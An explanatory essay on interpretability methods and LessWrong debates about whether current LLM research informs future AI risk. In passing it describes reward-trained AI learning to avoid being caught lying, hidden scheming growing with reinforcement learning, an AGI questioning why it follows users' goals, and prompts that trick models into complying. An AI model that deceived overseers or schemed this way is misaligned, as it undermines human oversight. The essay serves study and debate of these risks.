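# Does LLM research that is not aimed at future risks still teach us how transformers work?

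## What researchers study inside language models, and how the dispute arose

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by repeating that step. Almost all of these models are transformers, a neural network design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017. Engineers choose the design, but nobody writes the rules by which a model answers a chemistry question or refuses a request for a bomb recipe. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training text well. People cannot see why a model gives one answer rather than another by inspecting its weights, so interpretability researchers try to work that out.

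Researchers look inside language models for different reasons. Many want to fix faults in the models people use now, which get facts wrong, repeat stereotypes and are expensive to run. Others worry about the dangers of much more capable future AI, and they disagree among themselves about whether work on present-day faults helps them.

### From a sentence to a prediction

Given the unfinished sentence "Anna dropped the glass and it", a language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In this example, we assume each of the six words is one token. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, in a table with one row per vocabulary token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes what follows as a series of additions. Each token has its own running vector, called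 the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer computes two updates, one in its attention block and one in its feed-forward block, and adds each to the stream. The numbers computed along the way, called activations, depend on the text, while the model's weights do not.

At the start, the vector for "it" contains no information about a glass, because the table holds the same row for "it" in every sentence. Attention heads add that information. A head working on "it" compares that token's vector with the vectors of all six tokens (never with later ones) and computes a score for each. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive attention weights that sum to one. If aᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j, and xⱼ is the vector of token j, the head's output for token i is Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W, where W is a trained matrix. If a head puts 0.8 of its weight on "glass",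 most of what it adds to the stream of "it" comes from the vector for "glass". Separate trained matrices control which tokens a head draws on and what it passes along from them.

The feed-forward layer then transforms each token's vector separately from the others. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix. Geva and colleagues (2021), as reported by Ferrando and colleagues, compared this step to a memory. In this comparison, each column of the first matrix acts as a pattern detector. The strength of the match sets the activation of one "neuron", which determines how much of the corresponding row of the other matrix goes into the output. For example, a hypothetical neuron might respond to a fragile thing that somebody has just dropped, and its row would push the prediction towards "broke". Interpretability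 researchers have to find out whether real models contain neurons like this.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector for "it" by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In a toy vocabulary of three words, scores of 5 for "broke", 4 for "fell" and 0 for "sang" become probabilities of about 73%, 27% and 0.5%. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

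Because each component adds its output to the stream, the final score for "broke" is a plain sum, leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation. The sum has one term for every attention head, one for every feed-forward layer and one for the original vector, so a researcher can measure how much each component contributed directly. Indirect contributions are harder to trace. A head in an early layer may add nothing directly to the score for "broke" and still affect it greatly, because a head in a later layer uses what the early one added to the stream.

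### Four grades of knowledge about a model

Claims to know something about a model differ a lot in strength. The weakest describes a regularity in its behaviour. For example, a researcher might try the sentence with a hundred objects and find that "broke" is likely after glasses, plates and vases and unlikely after pillows. This requires no access to the model's internals and is enough for many purposes. But very different internals would produce the same pattern. The model might have something like a notion of fragility, or it might have stored a list of which verbs tend to follow which nouns. These would lead to different predictions for an object that the training text never mentioned.

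A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a model's activations. For the glass sentence, the researcher would record the residual stream at "it" at one layer across many sentences, label each sentence by whether the object is fragile, train the classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. If the classifier does well, the information is present at that layer in a form that a simple classifier can extract. A test of inputs and outputs cannot show what information the network carries in its middle layers, or where.

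A probe cannot show that the model uses the information. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the example of refusal, a chatbot's declining to help with a harmful request. If activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, that is evidence that refusal can be decoded there, but not that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. If all the harmful prompts in the data mention weapons, for instance, the probe may have learned to detect weapons. Usage of the word "representation" varies, and Ferrando and colleagues treat it as another word for activations. If an "internal representation" is instead a pattern of activations that carries information the model uses, a probe can establish only that the pattern carries the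 information.

To test whether a model uses a piece of information, a researcher has to change something inside the model. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on the glass sentence and saves the output of one attention head, then runs it on "Anna dropped the pillow and it", replacing that head's output with the saved one. If the probability of "broke" goes up, the head's output affects the prediction. Swapping an activation that only accompanies the cause would not change the prediction, so an intervention is better evidence than a probe. Ablation (switching a component off) and steering (adding a chosen vector to the activations to push behaviour in one direction) are also interventions.

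Researchers can also overstate what interventions show. Joshi and colleagues point out that a patching experiment may show that a component is sufficient to shift the behaviour on the prompts tested, but researchers then write as though they had found *the* mechanism. Other components might have the same effect, and the model might produce the behaviour without this one. Drawing on Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), Joshi and colleagues suggest patching in both directions, by restoring the component in a run where the behaviour is absent and then corrupting it in a run where the behaviour is present. Even a clean result in both directions applies only to the prompts tested.

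The strongest kind of knowledge is a mechanism that predicts new cases. For the glass sentence, the mechanism might be that one head carries fragility from the object to "it", and a feed-forward layer turns fragility into a higher score for "broke". The same mechanism should then work for "The glass that Anna's brother dropped" and for an invented object that the sentence describes as thin crystal. Disabling the head should make "broke" hardly more likely after a glass than after a pillow. Any of these predictions could fail, but the patching result on the original pair of sentences would stand even if they did.

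Joshi and colleagues rank evidence on a ladder taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which runs from correlations, through the average effects of interventions, to counterfactuals about a single case. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. As an example of a counterfactual, they ask which change to the activations would have made a model refuse a particular prompt that had tricked it into complying. Even a correct answer does not extend to other prompts without a model of how the parts of the computation fit together. A predictive mechanism therefore requires more than the top rung of the ladder, and the literature they cite includes many findings that did not meet that standard. Edits to a model's stored facts stopped working when someone rephrased the question, and probes failed on data unlike their training data.

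The wording of papers often hides which grade of evidence supports a claim. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with what each method could establish. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The comparison depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use out of habit without meaning to claim causation, so it measures loose wording more than wrong results. Still, to know what a study showed about transformers, readers have to look at the experiment rather than rely on its wording.

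Not everyone thinks researchers need to go this far. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, Nanda and colleagues (2025) want researchers to pick a proxy task on which success would mean progress towards the ultimate goal, and to judge methods by their results on that task. Joshi and colleagues object that success on the proxy is weak evidence about the goal unless it rules out internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail at the goal. This objection matters less for a fault in a product already on sale, where passing a good test may be enough, than for a danger in systems that nobody can test yet, where the difficulty is that success on the proxy may not carry over to the goal.

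### Practical and risk-directed research

That difference in goals separates the two bodies of work in the dispute. Practical LLM research aims at a present-day problem such as factual errors, bias or running cost. Editing a model's weights so that an assistant stops giving an outdated answer is practical research, no matter how deep inside the network the edit is. Risk-directed research is work that people choose because it bears on the dangers of more capable future AI.

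In one example of risk-directed research, Lucassen and colleagues (2024) tested whether models of the GPT-4 generation handle a hierarchy of goals sensibly, for instance by moving up from a subgoal to the goal it serves. Seth Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, explains why that might matter. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human ability in all areas.) A later system that does long projects on its own will have good reason to ask what its current subgoal is for. The same habit could lead it to ask why it follows the user's goals at all, and nobody can say with confidence what it would conclude. Only the reason for the experiment concerned future systems, since the models it tested were ordinary ones of their day.

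Both classes of research use probes and patching, so a study's methods do not show which class it belongs to. Ferrando and colleagues give the safety of highly capable systems and the correction of biases and errors in the same sentence as reasons to study the inside of language models. Some projects belong to both classes, such as research on refusal. A company needs its chatbot to decline harmful requests today, and a person who worries about later systems wants to know whether whatever produces the refusal would still work in a model whose help with a weapon would make a real difference. An experiment that steers a model into refusing is relevant to both concerns.

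Outsiders can also find it hard to tell what researchers intend. The forum comment *I support the “focus on downstream tasks” pivot* argues that for anyone worried about future systems, every task available now is a proxy. Such a person can work on a current problem or on a "model organism", a model that researchers have deliberately given some artificial property so they can study it. The comment leans towards model organisms. Someone who picks the current problem because it resembles a later danger is doing risk-directed research, even if a product team is running the same experiment.

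### The exchange on LessWrong

This version of the dispute comes from a thread on LessWrong, a web forum where many people who work on AI risk discuss their research. Cleo Nardo had set out the view, in a running page of short notes there, that today's safety experiments are poor stand-ins for the systems people fear but still worth running. Seth Herd replied in September or October 2025. According to his profile page, Herd studied human thought with neural network models of the brain for about 23 years and now works full-time on alignment, the problem of making advanced AI's goals fit humanity's.

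Herd agreed with Nardo almost entirely. He wrote that LLM research should concentrate much more on future risks and less on current ones, and that some of it is so irrelevant that the effort would be better spent elsewhere. But he expects AGI to develop from LLMs, so he thinks it is reasonable to study them even when the work is mostly practice and adds only a little to what people know about how transformers represent knowledge and produce behaviour.

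## The case that much LLM research is irrelevant and should be redirected

Herd's reply to Nardo combined two demands, and the word "redirect" covers both. The first is to aim LLM research at future risks. Researchers would keep the same models and probes, but might test whether a chatbot deceives its supervisors rather than whether it knows the capital of Australia. The second is to leave LLMs and work on something else, such as the mathematics of goal-seeking agents or the learning algorithms of the brain. These demands can conflict. If today's models have so little in common with dangerous AI that no finding carries over, an LLM experiment on deception is as useless for studying future risks as one on capital cities.

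The critics mostly target safety research and hardly mention work on bias or running costs. But if they are right that even experiments designed with future AI in mind do little to prepare us for it, practical research is unlikely to do much better.

### A different kind of mind

Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, begins by tracing the fear of AI to human behaviour. People steer the world towards their goals, they plot and deceive, and the cleverer ones do it better. People whose values differ only slightly have often been bitter enemies. A machine that outclassed humans as a clever person outclasses a dull one could therefore be lethal even if its values were only a little off. The classical worries concern systems that pursue goals as people do, and humans and some human groups are the only known examples.

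By 2023, optimists had studied LLMs, found no sign of a hidden planner inside them, and argued that the training process could never produce one. Ruthenis thinks they are right about LLMs but draws the opposite conclusion about AGI. He argues that if the dangerous kind of mind can plot in secret and LLMs cannot, then LLMs are not that kind of mind, and their good behaviour gives no reassurance about minds that are. He compares the optimists to someone who studies gorilla brains to win arguments about moral philosophy against humans.

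He also thinks that the same missing ability keeps LLMs harmless and prevents them from inventing new fields of science. AI companies want to remove that limit. He worries that a researcher could correctly conclude that LLMs are safe, then find a small change to the architecture that makes them much more capable, and never notice that the change has removed the reason they were safe.

The argument's weak point is its premise that anything generally intelligent must be able to plan in secret, as humans can. Ruthenis does not prove this, but argues that humans are the only known example of general intelligence, so the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that something like an LLM can become AGI.

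Commenters under the post disputed its conclusion on several grounds. One called "nearly no data" "pretty overstated", because researchers could get significant data from today's models through careful experiments on model organisms, even if watching ChatGPT behave well proves little. Ruthenis conceded that his liking for a provocative title might have swayed him, though he mostly stood by it. He then restated his argument that the computations today's best AIs run may lack something essential to an AGI's thinking, so it is bold to infer an AGI's limits from theirs. He agreed that current training shows something about how optimisation and rewards shape a network. The commenter found this position reasonable, and it is a far weaker claim than the title.

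Ruthenis had written that nobody would study the image classifiers of about 2010, small networks that recognised handwritten digits, and expect to learn which algorithms LLMs run. Another commenter replied that many people studied those classifiers precisely because they believed, correctly, that similar mechanisms could do much more, and that anyone sent back to 2010 to learn about LLMs should study neural networks. (The commenter lists backpropagation among the results of that work, though it is decades older, but this error doesn't affect the argument.) Ruthenis agreed that such a person would learn how to do interpretability on neural networks, how matrix multiplication implements algorithms, and which solutions gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, tends to favour, but said they would not learn "what precise algorithms" an LLM implements.

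With that answer, Ruthenis concedes much of what defenders of practical research argue. He accepts that work on a weak network teaches people how networks compute, and denies only that it reveals the particular algorithms of a stronger one.

Another objection is that a model that could not plan within a forward pass (one run of the network, which produces one token) might still plan at length in the text it writes for itself, where people can read it. The commenter who had called the conclusion overstated put about 15% on AI that can automate research and development but cannot plan within a single pass, and another commenter thought the chance much higher. In that case, research on whether a model's written reasoning matches its real computation would bear directly on the danger. Ruthenis replied that LLMs might become general agents this way, but his hunch was that it would probably take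 so much computing power that a new architecture would get there first. Part of his evidence was that AutoGPT, a 2023 program that ran an LLM in a loop to pursue a goal, kept failing. That evidence is thin and now old, but he still held his general view of LLMs in *A Bear Case* (2025), where he expected that no known line of progress would be enough to reach AGI.

In one exchange about how much LLMs count as evidence, a commenter objected to treating AGI as a yes-or-no property and asked instead how much dangerous goal-seeking a system needs at each level of ability. The commenter considered LLMs good news on this question because they write code and summarise novels on request, while an animal usually has to want a treat first. Ruthenis compared this to a tribe that adopts a stray puppy from a technologically advanced neighbour. The puppy's loyalty is no evidence of whether the neighbour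 plans to wipe out the tribe. The commenter answered that the tribe already knows how humans work, whereas nobody knows how future AI will work, so even weak evidence should count. The commenter put its strength at 1.5 to 1 or 2 to 1 in favour of AI that greatly speeds up science without dangerous goal-seeking, which would move somebody from 50% to 60% or 67%. That shift is too small for most people to stake their lives on, but it is more than "nearly no data".

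The analogy with humans is open to the same kind of objection. A commenter pointed out that humans could equally be used to argue that intelligent beings tend to care about each other and do not destroy the world. An analogy depends on a mechanism that the two things share, and Ruthenis had not named one that future AI must share with people. He replied that until someone has studied a real AGI or has a formal theory of one, his side has about as much evidence as the optimists. If he is right, this also weakens the case for redirecting research away from LLMs, because the work that would replace it is no better supported.

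Ruthenis's view also doesn't clearly imply that people should stop improving chatbots. One commenter concluded that if LLMs are a safe dead end, governments should encourage companies to sell them, so that money and talent stay away from more dangerous approaches. Ruthenis pretty much agreed, though he doubted that the major companies would be content with LLMs. By this reasoning, an engineer who makes an LLM cheaper to run would be doing some good without learning anything about AGI.

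### A different algorithm

Ruthenis doesn't say what the missing ingredient is, but Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make AI safe if it learns the way the brain does, has a specific answer. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than humans. Such a system would do things that random actions would never achieve, like founding and running companies for years, so there must be some explanation for how it finds the right actions. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. Either the system wants certain outcomes and searches for actions that bring them about, or it has learned to do what a skilled human would do in its place.

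He thinks LLMs get their abilities almost entirely by imitation, and that they are mostly nice because the people who wrote their training text were mostly not ruthless. A system that instead searches for whatever achieves its goal has no such protection, so if its designers reward it for not lying, it learns not to get caught lying.

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes uses invented numbers to illustrate how much imitation contributes. A model with random weights would write a certain difficult proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict mostly human text, raises the probability to 0.1%. Training on human or AI ratings raises it to 1%, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) on problems with checkable answers raises it to 30%. Pretraining therefore supplies 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten, or 95%. Byrnes claims 99%, but the difference matters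 little because the numbers are illustrative. A bigger question is whether factors of ten are the right measure. A user would care most about the last two steps, which raise the chance of finding the proof from 0.1% to 30%.

Byrnes expects AGI to come from a new form of actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning that involves no imitation of this kind. One part of such a system chooses actions, another estimates how good the results will be, and a learned model of the world lets the system plan ahead. From a safety perspective, he expects this AGI to have more in common with MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and Atari games, than with ChatGPT. Watching a kind person would teach it how that person behaves without making it want to be kind.

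He argues that the niceness of current models is poor evidence about ASI, even if LLMs get to superintelligence first. If LLMs keep relying on imitation, he says, they will never get far beyond human knowledge, and someone will build ASI another way. Pushing LLMs far beyond human knowledge would require adding the kind of goal-directed search that makes a system ruthless.

A commenter objected to the second half of this, arguing that reinforcement learning already makes up a growing share of LLM training and that a system that starts from imitation might keep roughly human goals as it becomes more capable. Byrnes asked the commenter to imagine millions of LLMs in a sealed virtual world for thousands of years. To build up new science there, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. He argued that only a process that judges ideas by their consequences could do this for so long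 without going badly wrong, and that it would gradually dilute what the LLMs had learned in pretraining. This may be right about the long run, but it is much less informative about the first few years in which an LLM with a lot of reinforcement learning could do serious harm, which are the years most people who study LLMs for safety have in mind.

The two halves of Byrnes's reply also lead to different recommendations. If a new approach replaces LLMs, researchers should move to other work. Byrnes, for example, works on how to write a reward function that would make a brain-like system value kindness for its own sake, which he considers unsolved. If LLMs themselves become dangerous through reinforcement learning, researchers should aim LLM research at that process. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes suspects that each gain in competence from reinforcement learning brings more hidden scheming relative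 to real niceness. He does not know whether better methods could prevent this, but researchers could start studying the question with the models available now.

Byrnes's argument is about where a system's goals and abilities come from. He says little in it about how a network stores a fact or moves information from one token to another, and the argument is compatible with a reinforcement-learning agent that uses a transformer. So a finding about transformers could help explain how such an agent recalls the capital of Australia, even if it is useless for predicting the agent's goals.

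How much would carry over depends on what the new approach keeps. Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, treats AI as a family tree and asks which ancestor AGI and LLMs would share. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. The best-known sceptics, Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, mostly object to LLMs and transformers rather than to everything before them. If they are right, general lessons about deep networks would be more likely to carry over than lessons about attention heads.

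Alexander estimates when a new paradigm might arrive. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *a* years has a *t*/(*a* + *t*) chance of ending within the next *t* years. The transformer had led the field for nine years, so the rule gives a 50% chance of an equally big advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% in about five years. The rule is crude and provides only weak evidence, but it does mean that people who expect a new paradigm can't assume they will have decades to study it before it matters. For those who accept Byrnes's view, this makes moving away from LLM research more urgent.

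### Parts that end up inside something larger

Dangerous AI might also contain LLMs without being much like one. Some critics expect the systems that matter to consist of many LLMs and a lot of ordinary software, with some parts checking the work of others. They compare today's LLM safety research to an imaginary project in a 1960s where engineers have transistors but no computers yet. The project's researchers want to prepare for cyberattacks decades ahead and to work empirically, so they catalogue the ways transistors fail. They show that transistors break in extreme conditions and that someone with physical access can tamper with them. Later engineers fix nearly all of these faults in the transistor itself or with simple error correction one level up. Attacks on individual transistors remain possible, but they are a tiny part of computer security, and the project taught nobody about stolen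 passwords or malicious email.

The comparison shows how a true finding can be irrelevant. Everything the project learned about transistors was correct, and computers still use them, but its engineers could not work out the weaknesses of the whole system from how transistors behave. Similarly, a researcher might establish exactly why a model repeats a false claim, while the builders of a larger system might deal with the problem by having three other models check each answer.

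Engineers can specify what a transistor is supposed to do in a page or two, but nobody can do that for an LLM. One reply to the comparison between LLMs and transistors is that the worst dangers will probably arise inside the parts that people cannot read, rather than in the software that humans write around them. Error correction also works best when the parts fail independently. If three copies of one model check each other and all have the same blind spot, the check adds very little. Someone who had studied the model by itself would be well placed to find that blind spot.

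People who accept the comparison have a reason to change what they study, but only a weak reason to stop studying LLMs. They could test groups of models that work together, or test whether a monitor catches what another model hides.

### Looking where the light is

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) accuses most AI safety researchers of working on problems that are easy to make progress on rather than those humanity must solve to survive. He compares them to the drunk in an old joke who lost his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

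Wentworth explains this partly by selection. He imagines two newcomers to the field, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when someone could tamper with the sensors that would reveal the truth. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another field. Bob works on debate, in which AIs argue against each other so that a human can judge who is right. He soon has some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. A field can fill up with people like Bob even if nobody in it is lazy or dishonest, because funders can easily see whether he has results but can hardly measure whether those results make human survival more likely.

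His second, less flattering explanation is that newcomers see the hard problem, find no way to start, and switch to an easier one within seconds. They justify the switch afterwards, for example by saying that the easier version is a useful first step.

Wentworth wants the field to recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, and to have them form a community mostly separate from the existing one. Of all the critics here, he comes closest to demanding outright that researchers leave. He thinks most of the field's current work will not help, though he doesn't say that everyone must stop experimenting on LLMs.

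In the post, Wentworth takes it as given that current research is misdirected and links to other posts for the argument. He also admits that, under his selection model, easy problems would dominate the field even if they were the right ones to work on. The model shows only that the popularity of LLM experiments is no evidence of their value, since they would fill the field whether or not they were valuable. This applies at least as much to practical research, where a lower error rate on a standard test is a publishable result.

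Later reviewers were divided. One wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is researchers sensibly choosing problems they can solve, and that Wentworth got checkable facts wrong, such as the technical background of the people in a well-known training programme. Another praised his account of how people turn away from hard problems, but disliked the idea that alignment exists to solve one big problem. This reviewer thought a researcher with good taste can do great work by following curiosity towards a deep scientific understanding. Research on tractable problems may teach us a lot about how transformers work, even if it does not solve alignment.

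### When safety research becomes product development

The last argument is that some work meant to reduce existential risk gradually turns into product safety work, through a series of reasonable steps. Researchers reason that advanced AI could kill everyone, so alignment is the most important problem. They can only experiment on the models they have, so they should learn to align those. Soon they are testing chatbots for bad behaviour, trying to trick them into it, and monitoring them in use. An AI company's own safety team would do this anyway, because customers will not buy a product that embarrasses them.

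The LessWrong post *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* makes the same distinction. Product alignment means that an AI does approximately what people ask of it, as far as anyone can test. Superintelligence alignment means knowing how to build a mind that would remain safe if it became far more capable than humans. According to the post, product alignment gets most of the attention because it suits the skills of AI companies, it makes their products more useful, experiments give quick answers, and funders can judge the results. The author estimates that only several dozen people in the world work on the main obstacles to superintelligence alignment.

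A sceptical commenter asked what evidence there was that current methods would stop working on more capable models, and suggested that a model that had learned to follow a set of written principles might build successors that held to them even more deeply. Another commenter asked, a little sarcastically, for evidence that the methods would keep working. Neither got an answer. The author said that showing why each method fails would take a separate post. A third commenter suggested a practical dividing line, which is whether a method still works where humans are not good supervisors. People can check whether a team has reduced gender stereotypes in job advertisements by reading the advertisements, but nobody can check a superintelligence's new theory of physics that way.

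This argument mainly supports the demand to aim better. The post allows that well-behaved products might help with the harder research, as long as someone eventually solves the harder problem. The argument also supports a third request, about money. Charitable funders who care about existential risk usually look for neglected problems, and a problem that every AI company pays people to solve is not neglected. Some critics also worry that safer products speed up the industry, and *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI capabilities.

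None of this affects whether the findings are true. A measurement of what happens inside a model when it refuses a request is no less accurate because a company could have paid for it. The criticism also applies least to practical researchers who never claimed to be reducing existential risk. Some critics complain that loose experiments with "existential risk" in the title attract more money and attention than careful studies that claim only to explain how LLMs work. They want funders to be stricter about the loose experiments and don't object to the careful studies.

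## The case that practical research is worth doing even if it teaches little

Herd agrees with the critics that some LLM research is irrelevant, but he defends LLM research as a whole based on a forecast about where AGI will come from. Other defences rest on the value of practice, how scientific discoveries happen, and the harm AI already does. Any of these defences could fail without undermining the others.

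### If AGI descends from LLMs

Herd's first premise is that AGI will probably be developed from LLMs, for reasons he had given in earlier discussions on LessWrong. He thought that a bit of work on episodic memory (a record of particular past events) and executive function (control over what to do next) would turn an LLM into AGI, though it would need perhaps ten times as many calls to the model as ordinary prompting. He expected progress beyond human level to be slower, possibly much slower, because humans wrote the training text.

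He also saw little practical hope of pausing AI progress. A long pause would give slower approaches, such as a mathematical theory of goal-seeking agents, time to mature before anyone needed them. He thought almost all of the technical alternatives would achieve even less than LLM research. He makes an exception for good communicators, who he thinks should warn people and try to slow AI progress. If he is right on all three points, it makes sense to study LLMs even when the work is mostly practice.

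Some invented numbers show how much his argument depends on his low opinion of the alternatives. Suppose AGI has a 70% chance of descending from LLMs, and a year of LLM research is worth 2 units of safety if it does and nothing if it doesn't. The expected value is 1.4 units. Suppose also that a year spent on the mathematics of agents has only a 5% chance of getting anywhere, but would be worth 20 units if it did, whatever AGI turns out to be. Its expected value is 1 unit, so LLM research is the better choice. If the mathematics has a 10% chance instead, its expected value is 2 units, which is more than 1.4 and equal to what LLM research would be worth if AGI were certain to descend from LLMs. Informed people might put the chance of descent from LLMs anywhere between 30% and 90%, a factor of three. Their estimates of the chance that a new theory of agents will work could easily differ by a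 factor of ten or more, and nobody has a good way to measure that chance.

The forecast has since gained some support. One forum writer, who had earlier made more sceptical predictions about LLMs, conceded a bet after seeing the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The writer also called very short timelines more likely than not and moved to research that would yield results sooner. This is weak evidence because it is only one person's change of mind.

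A critic in another discussion objected that even if the first dangerous AGI is an LLM, it may not share the traits that current models have because they still lack certain abilities. This extends Ruthenis's objection to cover AGI descended from LLMs. It casts more doubt on findings about obedience than on findings about how a network copies a name from one sentence to the next.

Herd also accepts that a little research should prepare for AGI that is nothing like an LLM, provided that its supporters argue for it and don't merely hope. In a related discussion, one participant suggested that such a scenario is worth thinking through if its chance is above 10%. The same rule justifies LLM research even to people who think it unlikely, but not absurd, that AGI will descend from LLMs.

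This is only a weak defence of practical research in particular, because Herd compares studying LLMs with studying other things. Within LLM research, he wants far more attention on future risks, and he sees easy gains in working out which new problems will appear once AI descended from LLMs becomes dangerous. By his reasoning, an experiment on why a chatbot repeats stereotypes may be better than a weak theory of agents but still worse than an experiment on how LLMs reason about their goals. He thinks the work's relevance depends on the individual research programme, but he gives no test for judging it.

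Researchers who leave LLM experiments for theory can still work on LLMs. A participant in the same thread argued that theory about LLM-based systems capable of taking over is neglected, possibly because people who experiment on LLMs distrust theory and theorists dislike how messy LLMs are. The participant thought theory was highly useful when well directed and almost useless when poorly directed, which is roughly what Herd says about experiments.

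### Practice before the real case

Nardo is harsher about today's experiments than many critics are. Nardo originally called them "kinda 'bullshit'", then changed this to "weak proxy". Nardo thinks the systems that matter are AIs that could cause a catastrophe if their makers deployed them carelessly. Those did not exist when Nardo wrote, so experiments on weaker models teach us little about them.

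Nardo still defends running such experiments, because researchers' time will be worth far more later. Nardo expects about 90% of the real safety work to happen in a short period between when a company finishes training the first such model and when it starts using the model internally. Delay during that period might cost the company a billion dollars a day in revenue, with rivals close behind. The company might also have far fewer safety researchers than the whole field has now. Their time would be so valuable that it would be worth spending months today to save them days, or even hours. A three-month project takes about 90 days, so if it has only a one in ten chance of saving a day later, Nardo has to believe that a day then is worth at least 900 days now.

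Nardo expects earlier research to save effort in three ways. Researchers might learn from an earlier experiment which technique to try first, even if its exact numbers don't apply to the new model. They could use software already built for today's experiments, such as Inspect, a framework for testing models, and TransformerLens, a library for reading and changing activations. They would also know who is good at what, such as studying the model's internals or trying to break its safeguards.

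Practical research could supply the software and the experienced people. Someone who uses activation patching to find out why a model gets capitals wrong learns to patch activations, whatever the purpose. Practical research is less likely to supply good advice on which technique to try first. Nardo recommends risk-directed research, in which researchers start with a problem expected in the critical period, reason about it, find something uncertain, and only then build an experiment on a current model that roughly captures it. Nardo also advises against trying to prove present models safe, because the best argument for their safety is that they are too weak to do great harm, and that argument will be useless for a stronger model.

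Some people doubt that most of the useful work will come so late. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* suggests that those who expect this may be short of ideas, though it concedes that their view has some logic. If AI comes to dominate alignment research, people might do better to work out how to get safe work out of it than to struggle with the problems themselves. The value of today's work would then depend on how human and AI research combine. If AIs add the equivalent of 1,000 years of research on their own, one more year of human research beforehand raises the total by about 0.1%. If they instead multiply what people have already worked out by ten, starting with twice as much knowledge doubles the result.

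Automation also reduces the value of some preparation, because a tool that takes a person half a year to build isn't worth much in advance if an agent can later write it in an afternoon. A commenter who favours building automated safety research advised people to put off large engineering projects that AI agents will soon be able to do. It might be better to finish ten small projects in six months and then a big one in two more than to spend seven months on the big one alone. The commenter still wanted people to build the infrastructure for automated research early, because fitting new AI abilities into real projects takes time.

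Another commenter doubted that there would be a distinct critical period. A company might keep adding and swapping parts in a system made of several models and tools, and realize only much later that the whole system had become dangerous. That would weaken Nardo's case for trading months for hours, since no particular hours would be especially valuable. It would also make today's experiments less artificial, because the dangerous system would differ only slightly from the one before it.

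The most serious objection in the thread is that weak experiments can do harm because people may give them too much weight. Suppose an experiment on small models favours technique A over technique B, but the result has no connection with what happens in large ones. A perfect reasoner would still consider the two equally promising and lose only the time the experiment took. A real team might end up 80% sure of A, skip B, and overlook a fatal problem with A that it would have noticed without the experiment. The critic feared that this would slow researchers down in the critical period or make them fail outright.

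Nardo conceded the point and said it was part of the reason for writing the view down. According to Nardo, experienced researchers know how weak the proxies are and are good at warning others to treat the results as rough at best, but junior researchers tend to believe the numbers anyway and take the warnings for ordinary modesty. The critic answered that experienced researchers are probably fooling themselves too, because the proxies are too weak to support even rough conclusions, and that people should ignore the results completely.

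That last reply alludes to *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring*, an essay that opens with a data scientist at a startup. The company tested changes to its sign-up pages, and some raised the share of users who continued by about 10%. Later the data scientist found that slow servers had a much larger effect. The test seemed to show which screen users preferred, but the different screens had mostly changed when users met the delay. According to a footnote, the figures are invented but the story is true in outline. Something similar could easily happen with LLMs, where a method that seems to make a model more honest may only make it answer "I don't know" more often.

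The essay's remedy is to measure many things at once, with instruments that show what nobody thought to look for. Edward Jenner's controlled trial produced one vaccine, and nearly a century passed before the next, whereas Louis Pasteur's work with a microscope led to several in quick succession. For AI, the essay suggests that interpretability tools may be a major bottleneck. The essay behind the objection therefore supports Nardo's case about tools, while disputing the case about lessons from results. It also supports practical research that looks inside models rather than reporting one score. A reader of the essay pointed out that anyone who measures enough variables will find some that correlate by chance, so researchers still need to test what they find on new data.

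Neither side offered evidence of how often researchers put too much weight on results. Nardo's distinction between experienced and junior people is plausible, but Joshi and colleagues found a lot of wording in interpretability papers that could be read as too strong, and papers are the main way results reach people who did not run the experiments. Tools and trained people would still be valuable even if the critic is right about every table of results. Whether that value outweighs the false confidence depends on how much people trust the tables.

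### Discoveries that nobody planned

Both arguments so far depend on research being useful in a future that people can at least roughly predict. A commenter on the Alignment Forum thinks that judging research this way does damage. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced that it would choose its work by how much it helped AGI go well, and the commenter replied that scientists make important contributions mostly through open-ended curiosity and a wish to uncover deep truths. Isaac Newton and Charles Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. They would have done even worse if they had considered only plans that would bring benefits within ten years. The commenter called this a provocative version of the claim, which is about the greatest breakthroughs rather than research in general.

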